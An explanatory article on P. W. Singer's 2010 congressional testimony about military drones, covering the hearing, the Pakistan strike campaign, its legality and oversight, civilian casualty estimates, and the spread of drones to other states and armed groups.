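# P. W. Singer's 2010 congressional testimony on unmanned systems

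## What was the hearing, and what did Singer say there?

On 23 March 2010 Peter Warren Singer, a defence scholar at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, testified about robots in war before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The hearing was titled "Rise of the Drones: Unmanned Systems and the Future of War". An unmanned system is an air, ground or sea vehicle with no one aboard, steered by a distant operator or by its own software. Drones are unmanned aircraft, and they range from models that soldiers launch by hand to the Predator and the Reaper, which carry missiles. Singer, who is not the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer, spoke first of eight witnesses. He argued that the United States had taken up these machines far faster than its government had worked out who may order a strike, who may own a drone, which laws apply and who builds the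 hardware.

### The subcommittee and its witnesses

An oversight subcommittee monitors the executive branch. It questions officials and outside experts in public, asks for records, and requests audits from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Other committees draft the defence budget and any resolution authorizing war, so an oversight subcommittee can mostly just keep asking questions and publicizing what it learns. John Tierney, a Democrat from Massachusetts, chaired this one, the Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs. Jeff Flake, a Republican from Arizona, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

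The official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Rise of the Drones* (2011), records that five of the subcommittee's 22 members attended and three of them asked questions. Tierney opened with video clips ranging from a household robot and a cat to an Army drone attacking fighters in Iraq. Votes on the House floor interrupted the hearing twice, and Tierney warned a protester in the audience to sit down or leave. He presented the session as an introduction to a topic new to the subcommittee and did not expect it to settle anything.

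Singer shared the first panel with four others. Edward Barrett directed research at the Naval Academy's ethics centre, Kenneth Anderson taught law at American University, and John Jackson taught a course on unmanned systems at the Naval War College. Michael Fagan, a retired Marine colonel, represented the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, which promotes the industry. The second panel consisted of government officials. Michael Sullivan ran GAO's work on weapons buying, Dyke Weatherington oversaw drone purchases at the Pentagon, and Kevin Wolf handled export controls at the Commerce Department. Nobody from the CIA testified, and no witness opposed armed drones outright. A news report that Common Dreams republished called the panel "largely pro-drone". That seems fair, although Singer and Barrett both gave warnings.

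### American drones in March 2010

Tierney said at the hearing that the Pentagon's drone inventory had grown from 167 aircraft in 2002 to over 7,000. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2008) lists fewer than 50 for 2000. Sullivan also said "more than 7,000" aloud, but the text he submitted, Sullivan (2010), *Defense Acquisitions*, gives "more than 6,000" for 2008, and Weatherington, whose office tracked the inventory, said over 6,500. On any of these figures, the fleet had grown roughly fortyfold in eight years or less, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes similar growth between 2002 and 2010.

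Most of the 7,000 drones could carry out surveillance but could not fire weapons. Weatherington said that the services had received over 4,700 Ravens, a small surveillance drone that a soldier throws into the air. (Some of those had presumably crashed or worn out by 2010, so fewer would have been in service.) Sullivan listed eight of the larger and more expensive types, and only three of them carried weapons: the Predator, the Reaper and the Sky Warrior, an Army variant of the Predator. As of July 2009, the Pentagon planned to buy a total of 570 drones of those three types.

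The United States was using armed drones in two different ways. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military flew them openly, much as it flew other aircraft in support of troops. In Pakistan, the CIA used them for targeted killing, meaning planned lethal strikes on chosen people, often far from any battlefield. The government did not officially acknowledge these strikes, although Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, had publicly praised drone strikes as "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders. Anderson wrote in *Drone Warfare and UAVs in House Subcommittee Hearing* (2010), posted on the international-law blog Opinio Juris the day after the hearing, that the Pakistan programme was a matter of "official denial, not secret". Mariner wrote in *Questions for the Obama Administration on its Drone Warfare Program* (2010) that American reliance on drones had increased greatly since Barack Obama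 became president in January 2009.

The legal basis for much of this was a law then eight and a half years old. On 14 September 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), called "the 2001 authorization" from here on. The President signed it on 18 September. Its single operative sentence allows the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that he determines planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The force must be meant to prevent further terrorism against the United States by the same parties.

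In that sentence, Congress named no enemy or country, set no end date, and left the President to determine who qualified. The only real limit is the link to the September attacks. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has approved, and a second clause makes the 2001 resolution count as that approval. The 2001 text refers to the "United States Armed Forces" and never mentions the CIA. Anderson told the subcommittee that the administration's lawyers, had they been in the room, would have said the authorization covered the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, as long as the targets had some connection to al-Qaeda or to those responsible for the September attacks. Singer did not mention the law in either version of his statement.

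The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) is still in force. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, complains that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable reading, while Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, considers it "not terribly important today".

### Why Tierney called Singer

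At Brookings, Singer directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative, a programme on the future of war. He had already written books on private military companies and child soldiers, and had coordinated the defence policy task force of Obama's 2008 campaign. But he was at the hearing because of *Wired for War*, his 2009 book on military robotics, which Tierney said he was in the middle of reading. For the book, Singer interviewed robot scientists, the science fiction writers who inspire them, 19-year-old drone operators, four-star generals, Iraqi insurgents, Pakistani generals, newspaper editors in the Middle East, military lawyers, and staff at Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. The testimony draws on these interviews for its many quotations from unnamed officers and judges, so a good part of its evidence is what people told Singer, which readers can't check.

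Before the questions began, Tierney, the chairman, thanked Singer for having helped the subcommittee "a while back" to think through what to ask the witnesses. The effect shows in Tierney's opening remarks, which raised the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the need for congressional authorization, the stress on remote pilots, the role of contractors, and the danger of drones in the wrong hands. Singer's statement covers all of these, and Tierney quoted a Newsweek article of Singer's by name. Where the two agree, then, they shouldn't be counted as having reached the same view independently. Two other witnesses also knew Singer's work firsthand. Jackson thanked him for supporting the Naval War College course, and Barrett mentioned a lecture Singer had given to the Naval Academy's whole second-year class.

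Singer had already made most of the testimony's arguments in an early 2009 Democracy Now! broadcast, *Wired for War*, including the comparison between drones and open-source software. His count of American drones rose from 5,300 in the broadcast to 7,000 in the testimony, but he gave the same figures both times for ground robots (12,000) and other countries working on military robotics (43). At least those two figures were probably a year old or more when Congress heard them.

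### The written statement

Witnesses before Congress usually submit a long written statement for the record and then speak for about five minutes. Singer's statement, *Unmanned Systems and Robotic Warfare* (Singer, 2010), starts with the growth in the number of military robots. The force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had a handful of drones and no ground robots; seven years later the military had thousands of each. Singer wrote that these were only the first generation, the equivalent of the Model T Ford or the Wright brothers' Flyer.

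He then described historical parallels that people in the field had offered him. Many scientists compared robotics with the "horseless carriage" of 1909 or 1910, which was so new that people could only describe it by what it lacked. The car went on to create suburbs, enrich the rulers of oil states and make traffic laws necessary. Bill Gates of Microsoft had compared robotics with computers around 1980. Others compared it with the atomic bomb in the 1940s, which nobody could uninvent. Singer used these parallels to define a revolutionary technology less by what it can do than by the hard social, legal, military and political questions it forces on people.

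Singer's parallels are weak evidence because they include only technologies that did change the world, and leave out those that were expected to but didn't. They also conflict with each other. The atomic bomb took a vast state project to build, and Singer says later in the same text that robots are unlike nuclear weapons for exactly that reason. The parallels do show why he thought 2010 was the time to ask questions about unmanned systems, before habits had formed.

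The body of the statement is a list of seven headings, each of them a question with more questions under it:

1. *Where is the (unmanned) military headed?* Singer worried that the services were buying fast and thinking slowly. They had yet to settle on doctrine (an agreed way of fighting with a weapon), to secure their data links, or to look after remote crews under a new kind of combat stress, and private contractors did 75% of the maintenance and weapons loading on systems like the Predator.
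2. *Are we engaged in three wars?* Besides the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan there had been 118 known drone strikes in Pakistan, and Singer asked why Americans did not regard those as a war.
3. *What are the perceptions of robots in war?* At home, combat footage on YouTube might turn war into entertainment. Abroad, people might see cowardice where Americans saw precision, and the strikes might recruit new enemies.
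4. *Who should be allowed to use this technology?* Border agents, a Florida police department, vigilante "border militias" and criminals had all taken an interest in drones. A federal judge had told Singer that the privacy disputes would probably reach the Supreme Court.
5. *Can the laws keep up?* An operator thousands of miles away, or a designer years earlier, may now make the decision that determines what a machine does. The Geneva Conventions date from the age of the 45 rpm record.
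6. *Will America go the way of Commodore Computers?* Commodore was an early leader in home computers that went bankrupt in 1994. Singer feared something similar for a country with no national robotics strategy.
7. *What does the "open source" revolution hold for us?* Much of the technology is on sale to anyone, and a hobbyist can build some of it at home, so security agencies should plan for what others will do with it.

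Singer closed by writing that almost all of these questions trace back to some policy gap, which arises because technology "races ahead of our institutions". He added that people used to debate such matters at science fiction conventions, and that serious people now had to address them.

The claim fits some of the seven better than others. Aviation rules written for aircraft with pilots and a law of war that predates the machines are clear cases of institutions lagging behind the technology. The claim fits the contractors less well, because outsourcing that work was a decision that could be reversed. On Pakistan, Congress already had a statute and the power to hold a debate, so if there was a gap, it was a lack of will. Singer's "almost all" allows for some exceptions. Apart from calling for broader threat planning and new rules on access to dangerous systems, his statement contains hardly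 any proposals for closing the gaps. Singer would reply that the policy answers lie within the questions, but that is true of a few of them at best.

### What he said aloud

At the hearing Singer cut the seven headings to four. He kept those on the direction of the military, the three wars and Commodore, and combined the two on access and law. He reduced the material on perceptions to a sentence or so, at the end of the passage on Pakistan, about how people abroad interpret the strikes. He dropped the science fiction conventions and added the airplane of 1918 to his list of historical parallels, saying it was the favourite comparison in the Air Force.

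One change went beyond length. In the written text, the absence of a debate in Congress is one of several possible reasons, each with a question mark, why nobody called the Pakistan campaign a war. Aloud, Singer said flatly that Congress had not debated whether to approve it. (The count had meanwhile gone up by one, to 119.)

Singer left the seventh heading, on the "open source" revolution, out of his spoken statement. He covered its substance from memory about an hour later, only because Flake asked for examples of criminals and other non-state actors using drones. He drew the parallel with open-source software and the contrast with aircraft carriers and atomic bombs, and he repeated the 9/11 Commission's phrase about a failure of imagination.

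### Was it the first hearing on drones?

The report that Common Dreams carried said that until that Tuesday Congress "hadn't even held a single hearing into the question". This is wrong if "the question" means drones in general. On 19 April 2007, a House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on the budget for drones and other surveillance systems. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAV) and Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2009), a GAO witness recalls testimony on unmanned aircraft to the same members in 2006. Sullivan was also on the 2007 panel. The subcommittee's chairman, Neil Abercrombie of Hawaii, wanted to know who was in charge of so many overlapping programmes.

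But "the question" in that news report was only whether the government had a legal justification for killing people with drones overseas. The claim may well be right about public hearings on that question, but the intelligence committees do most of their work in private. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Rise of the Drones II* (2011), Tierney said only that the March session was his subcommittee's first on the issue.

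The March session was only partly about the law. Anderson, whom the Republicans had invited, was the only witness who focused on the legality of the CIA's strikes. Most of the others discussed ethics, training, industry, purchasing or exports. Tierney held a hearing specifically on legality five weeks later, on 28 April, and brought Anderson back with three other law professors. Singer did not testify at that hearing.

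## Was the United States fighting a war that Congress had not debated?

Singer argued in his written statement that the drone campaign in Pakistan was a war by the old standards. He had counted 118 drone strikes there by 12 March 2010, more than American bombers carried out in the opening round of the Kosovo war eleven years earlier, which few people had trouble calling a war. Singer offered four possible reasons why Pakistan seemed different: the CIA ran the campaign outside the military's usual lines of authority, Congress had never debated it, Americans thought they were sacrificing nothing, or the meaning of "war" had changed. He didn't choose between them, and they can reinforce one another. If voters think they are sacrificing nothing, members of Congress feel little pressure to hold a debate, and without a debate people have one reason fewer to call the campaign a war.

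### The comparison with Kosovo

In his written testimony, Singer said the number of Pakistan strikes was "well over double" the Kosovo figure. When he spoke, he counted one more strike and said "about triple". Both phrases could describe the same ratio, but he never gave the Kosovo number or explained what he was counting.

The comparison most likely counts targets. According to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1999*, NATO flew 120 strike missions against 40 targets on the first night of the Kosovo war, and the 119 strikes in Pakistan are almost exactly three times 40. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* (1999) describes an initial plan of a few days and about 50 approved targets, which would make the ratio about 2.4. So the claim holds if one strike in Pakistan equals one target in Kosovo. If one strike equals one strike mission, NATO carried out about as many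 on the first night as the CIA did in nearly six years. Over the whole 78 days, NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties, almost 90 times the Pakistan total.

Singer wasn't wrong, since he said "opening round", but the comparison makes the Pakistan campaign sound more intense than it was. The trend was a better argument. Bergen and Tiedemann (2010), in *An Analysis of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan, 2004-2010*, counted 45 strikes in George W. Bush's whole presidency and 51 in 2009 under Obama, or about one a week. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, and it is hard to believe that Congress would have said nothing if pilots had been flying over the country every week to drop the bombs.

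Kosovo is an awkward precedent for another reason, which is that putting pilots at risk led to a debate but not to a decision by Congress. In April 1999, the House split 213 to 213 on a resolution authorizing the air campaign, and President Clinton continued the bombing.

### The CIA's part

Tierney asked Singer who should make decisions about strikes. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Singer answered that CIA lawyers were ruling on air strikes without the years of training that military lawyers receive, while political appointees and intelligence specialists planned what amounted to an air war. He added that their decisions weren't necessarily bad. He also quoted a line from his book, that drones were like "taking LBJ down to the foxhole". President Lyndon Johnson was notorious for helping to choose bombing targets in Vietnam, and live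 drone video lets any senior civilian do the same, minute by minute.

Kenneth Anderson, the law professor on the panel, thought the CIA was the right choice. He argued that a small covert strike can remove a terrorist without an open American military presence that both governments would have to defend in public, and so can prevent a larger war. In his written testimony, Anderson (2010) called the official deniability a "rather shredded fig leaf" but still thought it useful. He wanted Congress to amend the CIA's founding statute to explicitly permit the use of force, and to protect the officers involved from prosecution. He also wanted much more detailed reporting to Congress, and told the subcommittee that in return its members would have to get better at keeping secrets.

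Both men wanted Congress to do more. Singer complained that it had taken no position, for or against, while Anderson mostly wanted it to supervise more closely in private. Closer supervision would not by itself resolve Singer's complaint, because a committee can know every detail of a campaign that the full Congress has never approved.

Edward Barrett, from the Naval Academy's ethics centre, said that accumulating data contradicted critics' fears that people killing by remote control would be careless. He said remote crews had better sensors, less fear and anger, no need to protect themselves in a hurry, and a very clear view of what their missiles had done. When Flake pressed him, he conceded that the matter was contested, and he named no study, although he offered to send his sources. Singer agreed with him about the military, whose crews had shown "exceptional respect for the laws of war"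 and had to consult military lawyers before a strike. He said he couldn't answer about the CIA because the government did not even acknowledge its strikes. He was right to separate the two, because good behaviour by Air Force crews is no evidence about an agency with different lawyers and different rules.

### Was it legal?

Anderson believed that the strikes were lawful but was exasperated that the administration wouldn't explain why. He set out three positions in his written testimony. The traditional American view was that a war extends to wherever the enemy's fighters are, so the United States may attack them anywhere. Many international lawyers replied that the laws of war apply only within a theatre of fighting, and that outside it a planned killing with no attempt at arrest is an extrajudicial execution. Anderson agreed with them that an armed conflict exists only where fighting is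 sustained and intense. But he argued that a state also has a right of self-defence outside armed conflict, provided it attacks only when necessary and keeps harm to civilians proportionate.

Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, gave an explanation two days later, on 25 March. He told the American Society of International Law that American targeting, including with drones, complied with "all applicable law". In the text of the speech reproduced by Air Force Magazine, he used both available justifications, saying that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and that it could also act in self-defence. He cited the 2001 authorization as domestic authority.

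Koh then answered four objections. He said that members of an enemy force are lawful targets even when singled out by name, and gave the example of the American pilots who shot down the Japanese admiral responsible for Pearl Harbor. He said that the rules on targeting are the same for a drone as for any other weapon, and that a state at war or defending itself owes its targets no legal process before it kills them. He also said that a lawful strike on an enemy leader is not an "assassination", which American rules forbid. In this passage Koh did not mention the CIA or Pakistan, the part of the subject that had caused most of the controversy. Anderson still welcomed the speech in a postscript to his testimony.

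The subcommittee's second hearing, on 28 April, showed that the speech had settled little. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing record, Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame accepts drones on a real battlefield and even prefers them to high-altitude bombing. Outside a battlefield, she argued, everyone is a civilian for the purposes of lethal force, and a government may kill only as its police may, to save a life in immediate danger. She said a lawyer's memo could not turn Yemen into a battlefield. She also rejected the host government's consent as a justification, unless that government had invited the United States into a conflict it was already fighting. The 2002 strike in Yemen, which killed six people in a vehicle in a remote area, failed that test. According to O'Connell, the Air Force had refused to carry it out, and the CIA agreed to.

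David Glazier, a law professor and former naval officer, disagreed with her about where force was lawful. He argued that Congress had authorized force, that the conflict was real, and that an enemy fighter who crosses a border remains a target if the neighbouring state consents or fails to stop him. But he agreed that CIA crews were not lawful combatants, and he pointed out that the government was prosecuting prisoners at Guantanamo on the theory that fighting without a combatant's legal status is itself a war crime. On that theory, the CIA's own people were committing war crimes, and so were the officials who gave them their orders. None of the other three witnesses resolved this in their opening statements, though Anderson said later that a civilian who takes part in fighting doesn't necessarily break international law.

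Singer had asked whether the Geneva Conventions of 1949 could cope with a Reaper hunting an insurgent who hides in a house full of civilians precisely because he knows the rules. Glazier replied that the age of the law hardly matters, because much of it consists of general principles, such as attacking only military targets and avoiding excessive harm to civilians, which apply to a drone as easily as to a cannon. Koh had said much the same. Even O'Connell, who thought many of the strikes illegal, reached that view by applying the existing rules. The lawyers disagreed about who was doing the killing and where, and they would have disagreed in the same way about a CIA officer with a rifle. On this point Singer seems to have blamed the technology for a dispute about something else. The problem in his example is also much older than drones, since armies besieging towns faced it too.

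### How much Congress knew

At the April hearing, Flake asked William Banks, a national security law expert at Syracuse University, whether there was any evidence that Congress had not been kept sufficiently informed. Banks said he knew of none. He explained that since 1974 the law has required the President to approve each covert operation in a written "finding" and report it to selected members of Congress.

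In May 2012, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to a newspaper that her staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review the strikes. Airwars inferred from this that the meetings began in January 2010, two months before Singer testified. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012) describes staff from the House and Senate committees driving to CIA headquarters once a month to watch videos of the latest attacks. In a later statement, published by Lawfare as *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Committee Oversight of Targeted Killings*, Feinstein said there had been 35 meetings and that the committee received key details shortly after each strike. The committee had also been asking for the government's legal opinions since 2010.

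So a few dozen people in Congress were following the campaign closely while Singer was telling another committee that Congress had been silent. His claim still holds, because staff watching videos in a secure room did not amount to the debate and decision he was talking about. The reviewers' independence is also open to question. According to a report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in 2015, CIA officers had learned from the scandal over their secret prisons to brief the committees regularly, and the briefings gave the programme a "veneer of congressional oversight".

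### Civilian deaths and Pakistani opinion

Singer told Flake that estimates of civilian deaths ran from 20 to 2,000. When he traced some of them to their sources, the high ones often came from regional media, including a Pakistani newspaper quoting someone in Pakistan's intelligence service, and the low ones from American intelligence officials. His guess that the truth lay "somewhere in between" did not narrow the range.

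Bergen and Tiedemann had found the same spread. An unnamed American official had spoken of "just over 20" civilians killed in less than two years, while Pakistani authorities counted more than 700 in 2009 alone. From press accounts, Bergen and Tiedemann estimated that about 32% of the dead were civilians, a figure Tierney quoted at the hearing. Channel 4 News (2010) reported that by December 2010 they had counted 209 strikes and between 1,320 and 2,049 dead, about a quarter of them civilians, which works out to roughly 330 to 510 people. Zenko (2014) averaged three trackers and found 376 civilians among 2,878 dead in 371 strikes, or 13%. All of these counts depend heavily on journalists who could rarely reach the area and on judgments about who was a militant. Still, they put the likely number of civilian deaths in the hundreds, far from both ends of Singer's range.

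Singer was at least as concerned with how people saw the strikes. He wrote that foreign audiences might agree with an editor in Lebanon who saw them as "cruel and cowardly". "Drone" had become an everyday word in Urdu, and Pakistani rock songs described Americans as fighting without honour. He compared the United States with Israel in Gaza, which had become good at killing Hamas leaders but had also unintentionally become good at making 12-year-old boys want to join Hamas. At the hearing he called this a game of "whack-a-mole".

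The drone strikes were unpopular in Pakistan, where a Gallup poll in August 2009 found that only 9% of people approved of them. The evidence that they helped militants recruit is weaker. A bomber killed seven CIA officers and contractors at a base in Afghanistan in December 2009, and the head of the Pakistani Taliban called it revenge for a drone strike. Singer later cited Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in May 2010, as someone the strikes had drawn into terrorism. Such cases show that drones gave some people a motive, or at least a public justification, for attacks, but they can't establish whether the strikes produced more militants than they killed. Singer only ever raised this as a question.

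### Do drones make war easier to start?

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether drones might lower the threshold for war. He said American and Soviet forces had played games of chicken over the Arctic during the Cold War, and might have started destroying each other's aircraft if no crews had been aboard. Singer answered that the barriers to war had been falling for decades and that drones might let them "hit the ground". Congress had not declared war since the 1940s, he said, the draft was gone, and nobody bought war bonds or paid a war tax any more. Now a machine could do what people would once have called an act of war without any political debate beforehand. Singer said he had heard the same worry from a Human Rights Watch employee and an American special operations officer.

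Barrett partly agreed. He said that a state can defend a just cause more readily when war puts fewer of its soldiers at risk, but that leaders are also tempted to give up too early on the alternatives. He added that unmanned war still carries risk, because an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at has every reason to attack the American homeland.

Anderson had no patience with any of this. In his written testimony, he described a law student who complained that drones put too few American soldiers at risk, which reduced the "disincentives" to violence below their efficient level. Another student, visibly upset, objected that privileged law students had no business playing God with soldiers' lives. Anderson agreed with her. He considered drones a humanitarian advance and a response to enemies who broke the laws of war by hiding among civilians.

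Singer made the claim more strongly two years later in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (Singer, 2012). He wrote that drones remove "the last political barriers to war" because a politician who sends one never has to write a condolence letter. By then, the United States had carried out more than 300 strikes in Pakistan without a vote in Congress, though Singer said he supported most of them. His new evidence was Libya, where the United States joined a NATO air campaign in 2011. The White House argued that it could continue past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without a vote in Congress because the operation involved no American ground troops, no casualties and no serious threat of casualties. American drones carried out at least 146 strikes over the next six months. Libyan forces shot down an unmanned Navy helicopter in June, and the next day's newspapers did not report it.

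Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, replied within days in Duck of Minerva's *Bad Predator?* (2012). She accepted that the law and the practice of war no longer matched, but found that Singer's essay depended on five causal claims that nobody had properly tested. One was that weapons used from a safe distance make war more likely. She wanted data on whether countries that own them get into more conflicts, other things being equal. Another was that these weapons blur the line between soldiers and civilians, though Singer's own earlier book on private military companies suggested this was happening anyway. She also questioned whether such weapons lead elected leaders to avoid debate, whether debate prevents wars, and whether fear of casualties restrains the people who start them. She doubted the last claim because conscription and war had historically declined together.

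Carpenter quoted two other critics. Joshua Foust, in The Atlantic, blamed Congress for giving presidents the authority. A military blogger pointed out that people had made the same complaint about Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 1990s, which seriously weakens Singer's argument. Libya supports him less than it seems to, because the White House relied on the absence of danger to Americans, and cruise missiles or high-flying jets can achieve that too. NATO lost no pilots in combat over Kosovo. Pakistan is a better case for Singer, though only one case, because it is difficult to imagine either government tolerating hundreds of raids by crewed American aircraft.

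James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke later tested the part of the argument that concerns voters in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), using survey experiments on Americans. In a basic experiment of this kind, researchers give people matching accounts of a military operation, vary whether drones or troops carry it out, and compare how many approve. Walsh and Schulzke found that drones affect support for using force, but in a more qualified way than the critics had assumed. Even a large effect would be only a first step toward supporting Singer's claim, which was about presidents and Congress, and the American public was hardly consulted about the use of force in Pakistan.

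Anderson (2012), in *Peter Singer Is Not Peter Singer*, objected on moral grounds. He called it abhorrent to treat precise weapons as bad because they free leaders to use force. Denying politicians such weapons to restrain them, he argued, uses soldiers and civilians as "hostages". He was answering an article by someone else, who had confused the two Peter Singers, and his objection doesn't really apply to P. W. Singer of Brookings. Singer asked Congress to vote, and never asked for cruder weapons or for more Americans in danger. Anderson's own remedy, to deal with leaders and their powers directly, is nearly the same as Singer's.

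The Trump administration revived the argument from Libya in 2025. Reported CIA strikes in Pakistan had ended in 2018, but in September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. When the 60 days ran out, the administration told Congress that the War Powers Resolution did not apply, because drones were carrying out most of the strikes from too far away for anyone on the boats to hurt an American. Singer had complained about almost exactly this standard, nearly word for word, in 2012.

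The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a lethal operation outside a declared war zone, and the CIA reports its covert strikes to the intelligence committees. The boat strikes were not covert, and the President posted videos of them. That made it much easier for members of Congress to force the open debate that the strikes in Pakistan never had. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject a resolution to stop the boat strikes.

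## Could the spread of drones be controlled?

Singer was worried about other countries' drones as well as American ones. When Tierney asked the panel whether export controls could keep other countries from using the technology against American interests, Singer said no, comparing it to trying to control computers or cars. He thought the bigger question was how the United States could stay competitive.

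### The "open source" argument

Singer compared robots with open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter, because robots take so little industry to build and maintain. An aircraft carrier or an atomic bomb takes a huge industry, so very few governments have either. He concluded that drones would "inevitably pass into the wrong hands", and that small groups and even individuals would gain powers that had once belonged to great militaries.

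Singer (2010) had made the same case a few weeks before the hearing in a Newsweek article, *Defending Against Drones*. He wrote that at least 40 other countries had begun to build, buy and deploy drones, and that they would account for two thirds of the world's spending on them that year. Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired magazine, had built his own version of the hand-thrown Raven for $1,000. Singer also quoted a Homeland Security official, Jim Tuttle, who had scoffed at a conference, "What terrorist is going to have a Predator?" The Predator is a large aircraft with a trained crew and a long supply chain, so Tuttle had a point about it, but Singer was right to find the remark complacent because a terrorist doesn't need a Predator to do damage.

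In his testimony Singer gave the number as 43 countries instead of 40, because he was counting military robots of every kind. That figure was almost certainly too low. GAO had counted about 41 countries with drones alone in 2004, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2012) put the number at more than 75. The mistake helps Singer's argument, since drones were spreading faster than he told Congress, but only partly, because these counts treat a country with a few camera drones the same as one with aircraft that fire missiles. The comparison with open-source software fits camera drones far better than armed aircraft.

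### Hezbollah, the border and the burglars

When Flake asked for examples, Singer began with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and its 2006 war with Israel. In his written statement, he wrote that Hezbollah flew four drones, while Tierney had said three. The Israeli military's figures probably explain the difference. *How Israel's Drones Fought the War, Part II* (2006) takes them from Barbara Opall-Rome's reporting for Defense News. Hezbollah launched four Iranian-made Ababils, but one apparently exploded at launch, so only three flew. One of those crashed just inside Israel, and Israeli fighter jets shot down the other two.

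Tierney called them surveillance drones, but that seems to be wrong. The Israelis found nearly 10 kilograms of explosives in the wreckage of at least one. Milton Hoenig, a nuclear physicist, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hezbollah and the Use of Drones as a Weapon of Terrorism* that there were three drones, each with a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms, and that Israeli F-16s shot them all down. So Singer was justified in calling them weapons, though none seems to have hit a target.

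However, Iran supplied these drones; they were not homemade. Hoenig cites a report that about 30 Lebanese operatives had trained at Revolutionary Guard bases near Isfahan to fly an earlier model. The United States Institute of Peace cites an estimate of about 2,500 Hezbollah drones by mid-2024, and more than 300 launches at Israel by that July. ABC News' *The threat Israel didn't foresee* describes a programme that still received substantial help from Iran. Singer's prediction came true here, but Hezbollah got its drones from a friendly government, as armed groups have long got rockets, rather than by the route he described.

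The border militias are a closer match for his argument. An Arizona group, American Border Patrol, began testing a drone called the Border Hawk in 2003. According to the Reuters report quoted in *"VIGILANTES" USE DRONES ON BORDER PATROL* (2003), the aircraft cost $5,000 and had a wingspan of five and a half feet. It flew at 300 to 400 feet, low enough not to need federal certification. The group planned to find migrants and pass their coordinates to the official Border Patrol. Singer gave a price of $25,000 in Newsweek, perhaps for the whole system rather than one aircraft.

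A report in the Southeast Missourian describes a citizens' patrol in southern Arizona that had used a large model airplane for a year to show live video of border crossings on its website. But the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Glenn Spencer*, a profile of the group's leader, reports that the Border Hawk prototypes were too complicated and that Spencer moved on to something else. So amateurs could build a surveillance drone in 2003 but had trouble keeping one in regular use.

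The thieves in Taiwan whom Singer mentioned were two men with a toy helicopter. DPA's *Taiwan burglars use toy helicopter to spot targets* relays a local newspaper's account of the radio-controlled device, which was 21 centimetres long and could fly for 12 minutes. The men allegedly flew it to apartment windows to photograph the rooms, and broke in if nobody was home. Police suspected them of a dozen burglaries. The case was recent when Singer mentioned it, since Tobe (2010), in *Killer drones are coming back to bite us in the ass*, had connected the thefts with Singer's Newsweek article on 4 March. Singer's term, "robotic helicopters", makes the toy sound more advanced than it was. Still, it is his best example of technology that no government could keep from criminals, because no government is going to ban a toy that small.

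### The blind man who crossed the Atlantic

Singer told the subcommittee that Hitler's air force could not reach America, but that a 77-year-old blind man had since designed an unmanned aircraft that flew across the Atlantic. The man was Maynard Hill, whose model left Newfoundland on 9 August 2003 and landed in Ireland about 38 hours later. Science News Explores' *Model Plane Flies the Atlantic* describes Hill as legally blind and mostly deaf. Singer wrote in Newsweek that Hill was from Canada, but only the flight began there. The Associated Press reported that Hill lived in Silver Spring, Maryland.

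Singer didn't mention that Hill was far from an ordinary amateur. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Biography of Maynard L. Hill* lists 26 years at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where he managed research into unmanned aircraft, and then six as president of a company that designed them. He held many world records for model aircraft and had invented an autopilot that steadied a plane by sensing the atmosphere's electric field.

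Volunteers from three countries also helped Hill, according to Brown (2003) in *President's Perspective*. Brown, who took over from the autopilot and landed the model by hand, mentions four earlier models that fell into the sea. The fifth weighed no more than 5 kilograms, carried less than a gallon of fuel, and landed with about two ounces left. It had that much only because Hill had accidentally set the engine to burn less fuel than he intended.

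The comparison with the Luftwaffe doesn't work because Hill's plane carried almost no payload and flew east with help from the wind. It cruised at about 43 mph in still air, so without a tailwind it would have come down roughly 300 miles short of Ireland. An attacker flying west would normally face a headwind. Hill did show that by 2003 an autopilot and a satellite tracker could fit in a model airplane.

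None of Singer's four examples involved a small group making a weapon from things it could buy. Islamic State did this some years later, when it fitted small commercial drones to carry explosives. The Federation of American Scientists noted a video the group released of one of its drones dropping a bomb on an Iraqi target. In June 2025 Ukraine, a state but a badly outgunned one, smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at parked bombers. That August an armed group in Colombia used a drone to attack a police helicopter, and at least a dozen officers died. These cases make Singer's argument about cheap machines and great militaries look much stronger than his own evidence did.

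### "A few amateurs could shut down Manhattan"

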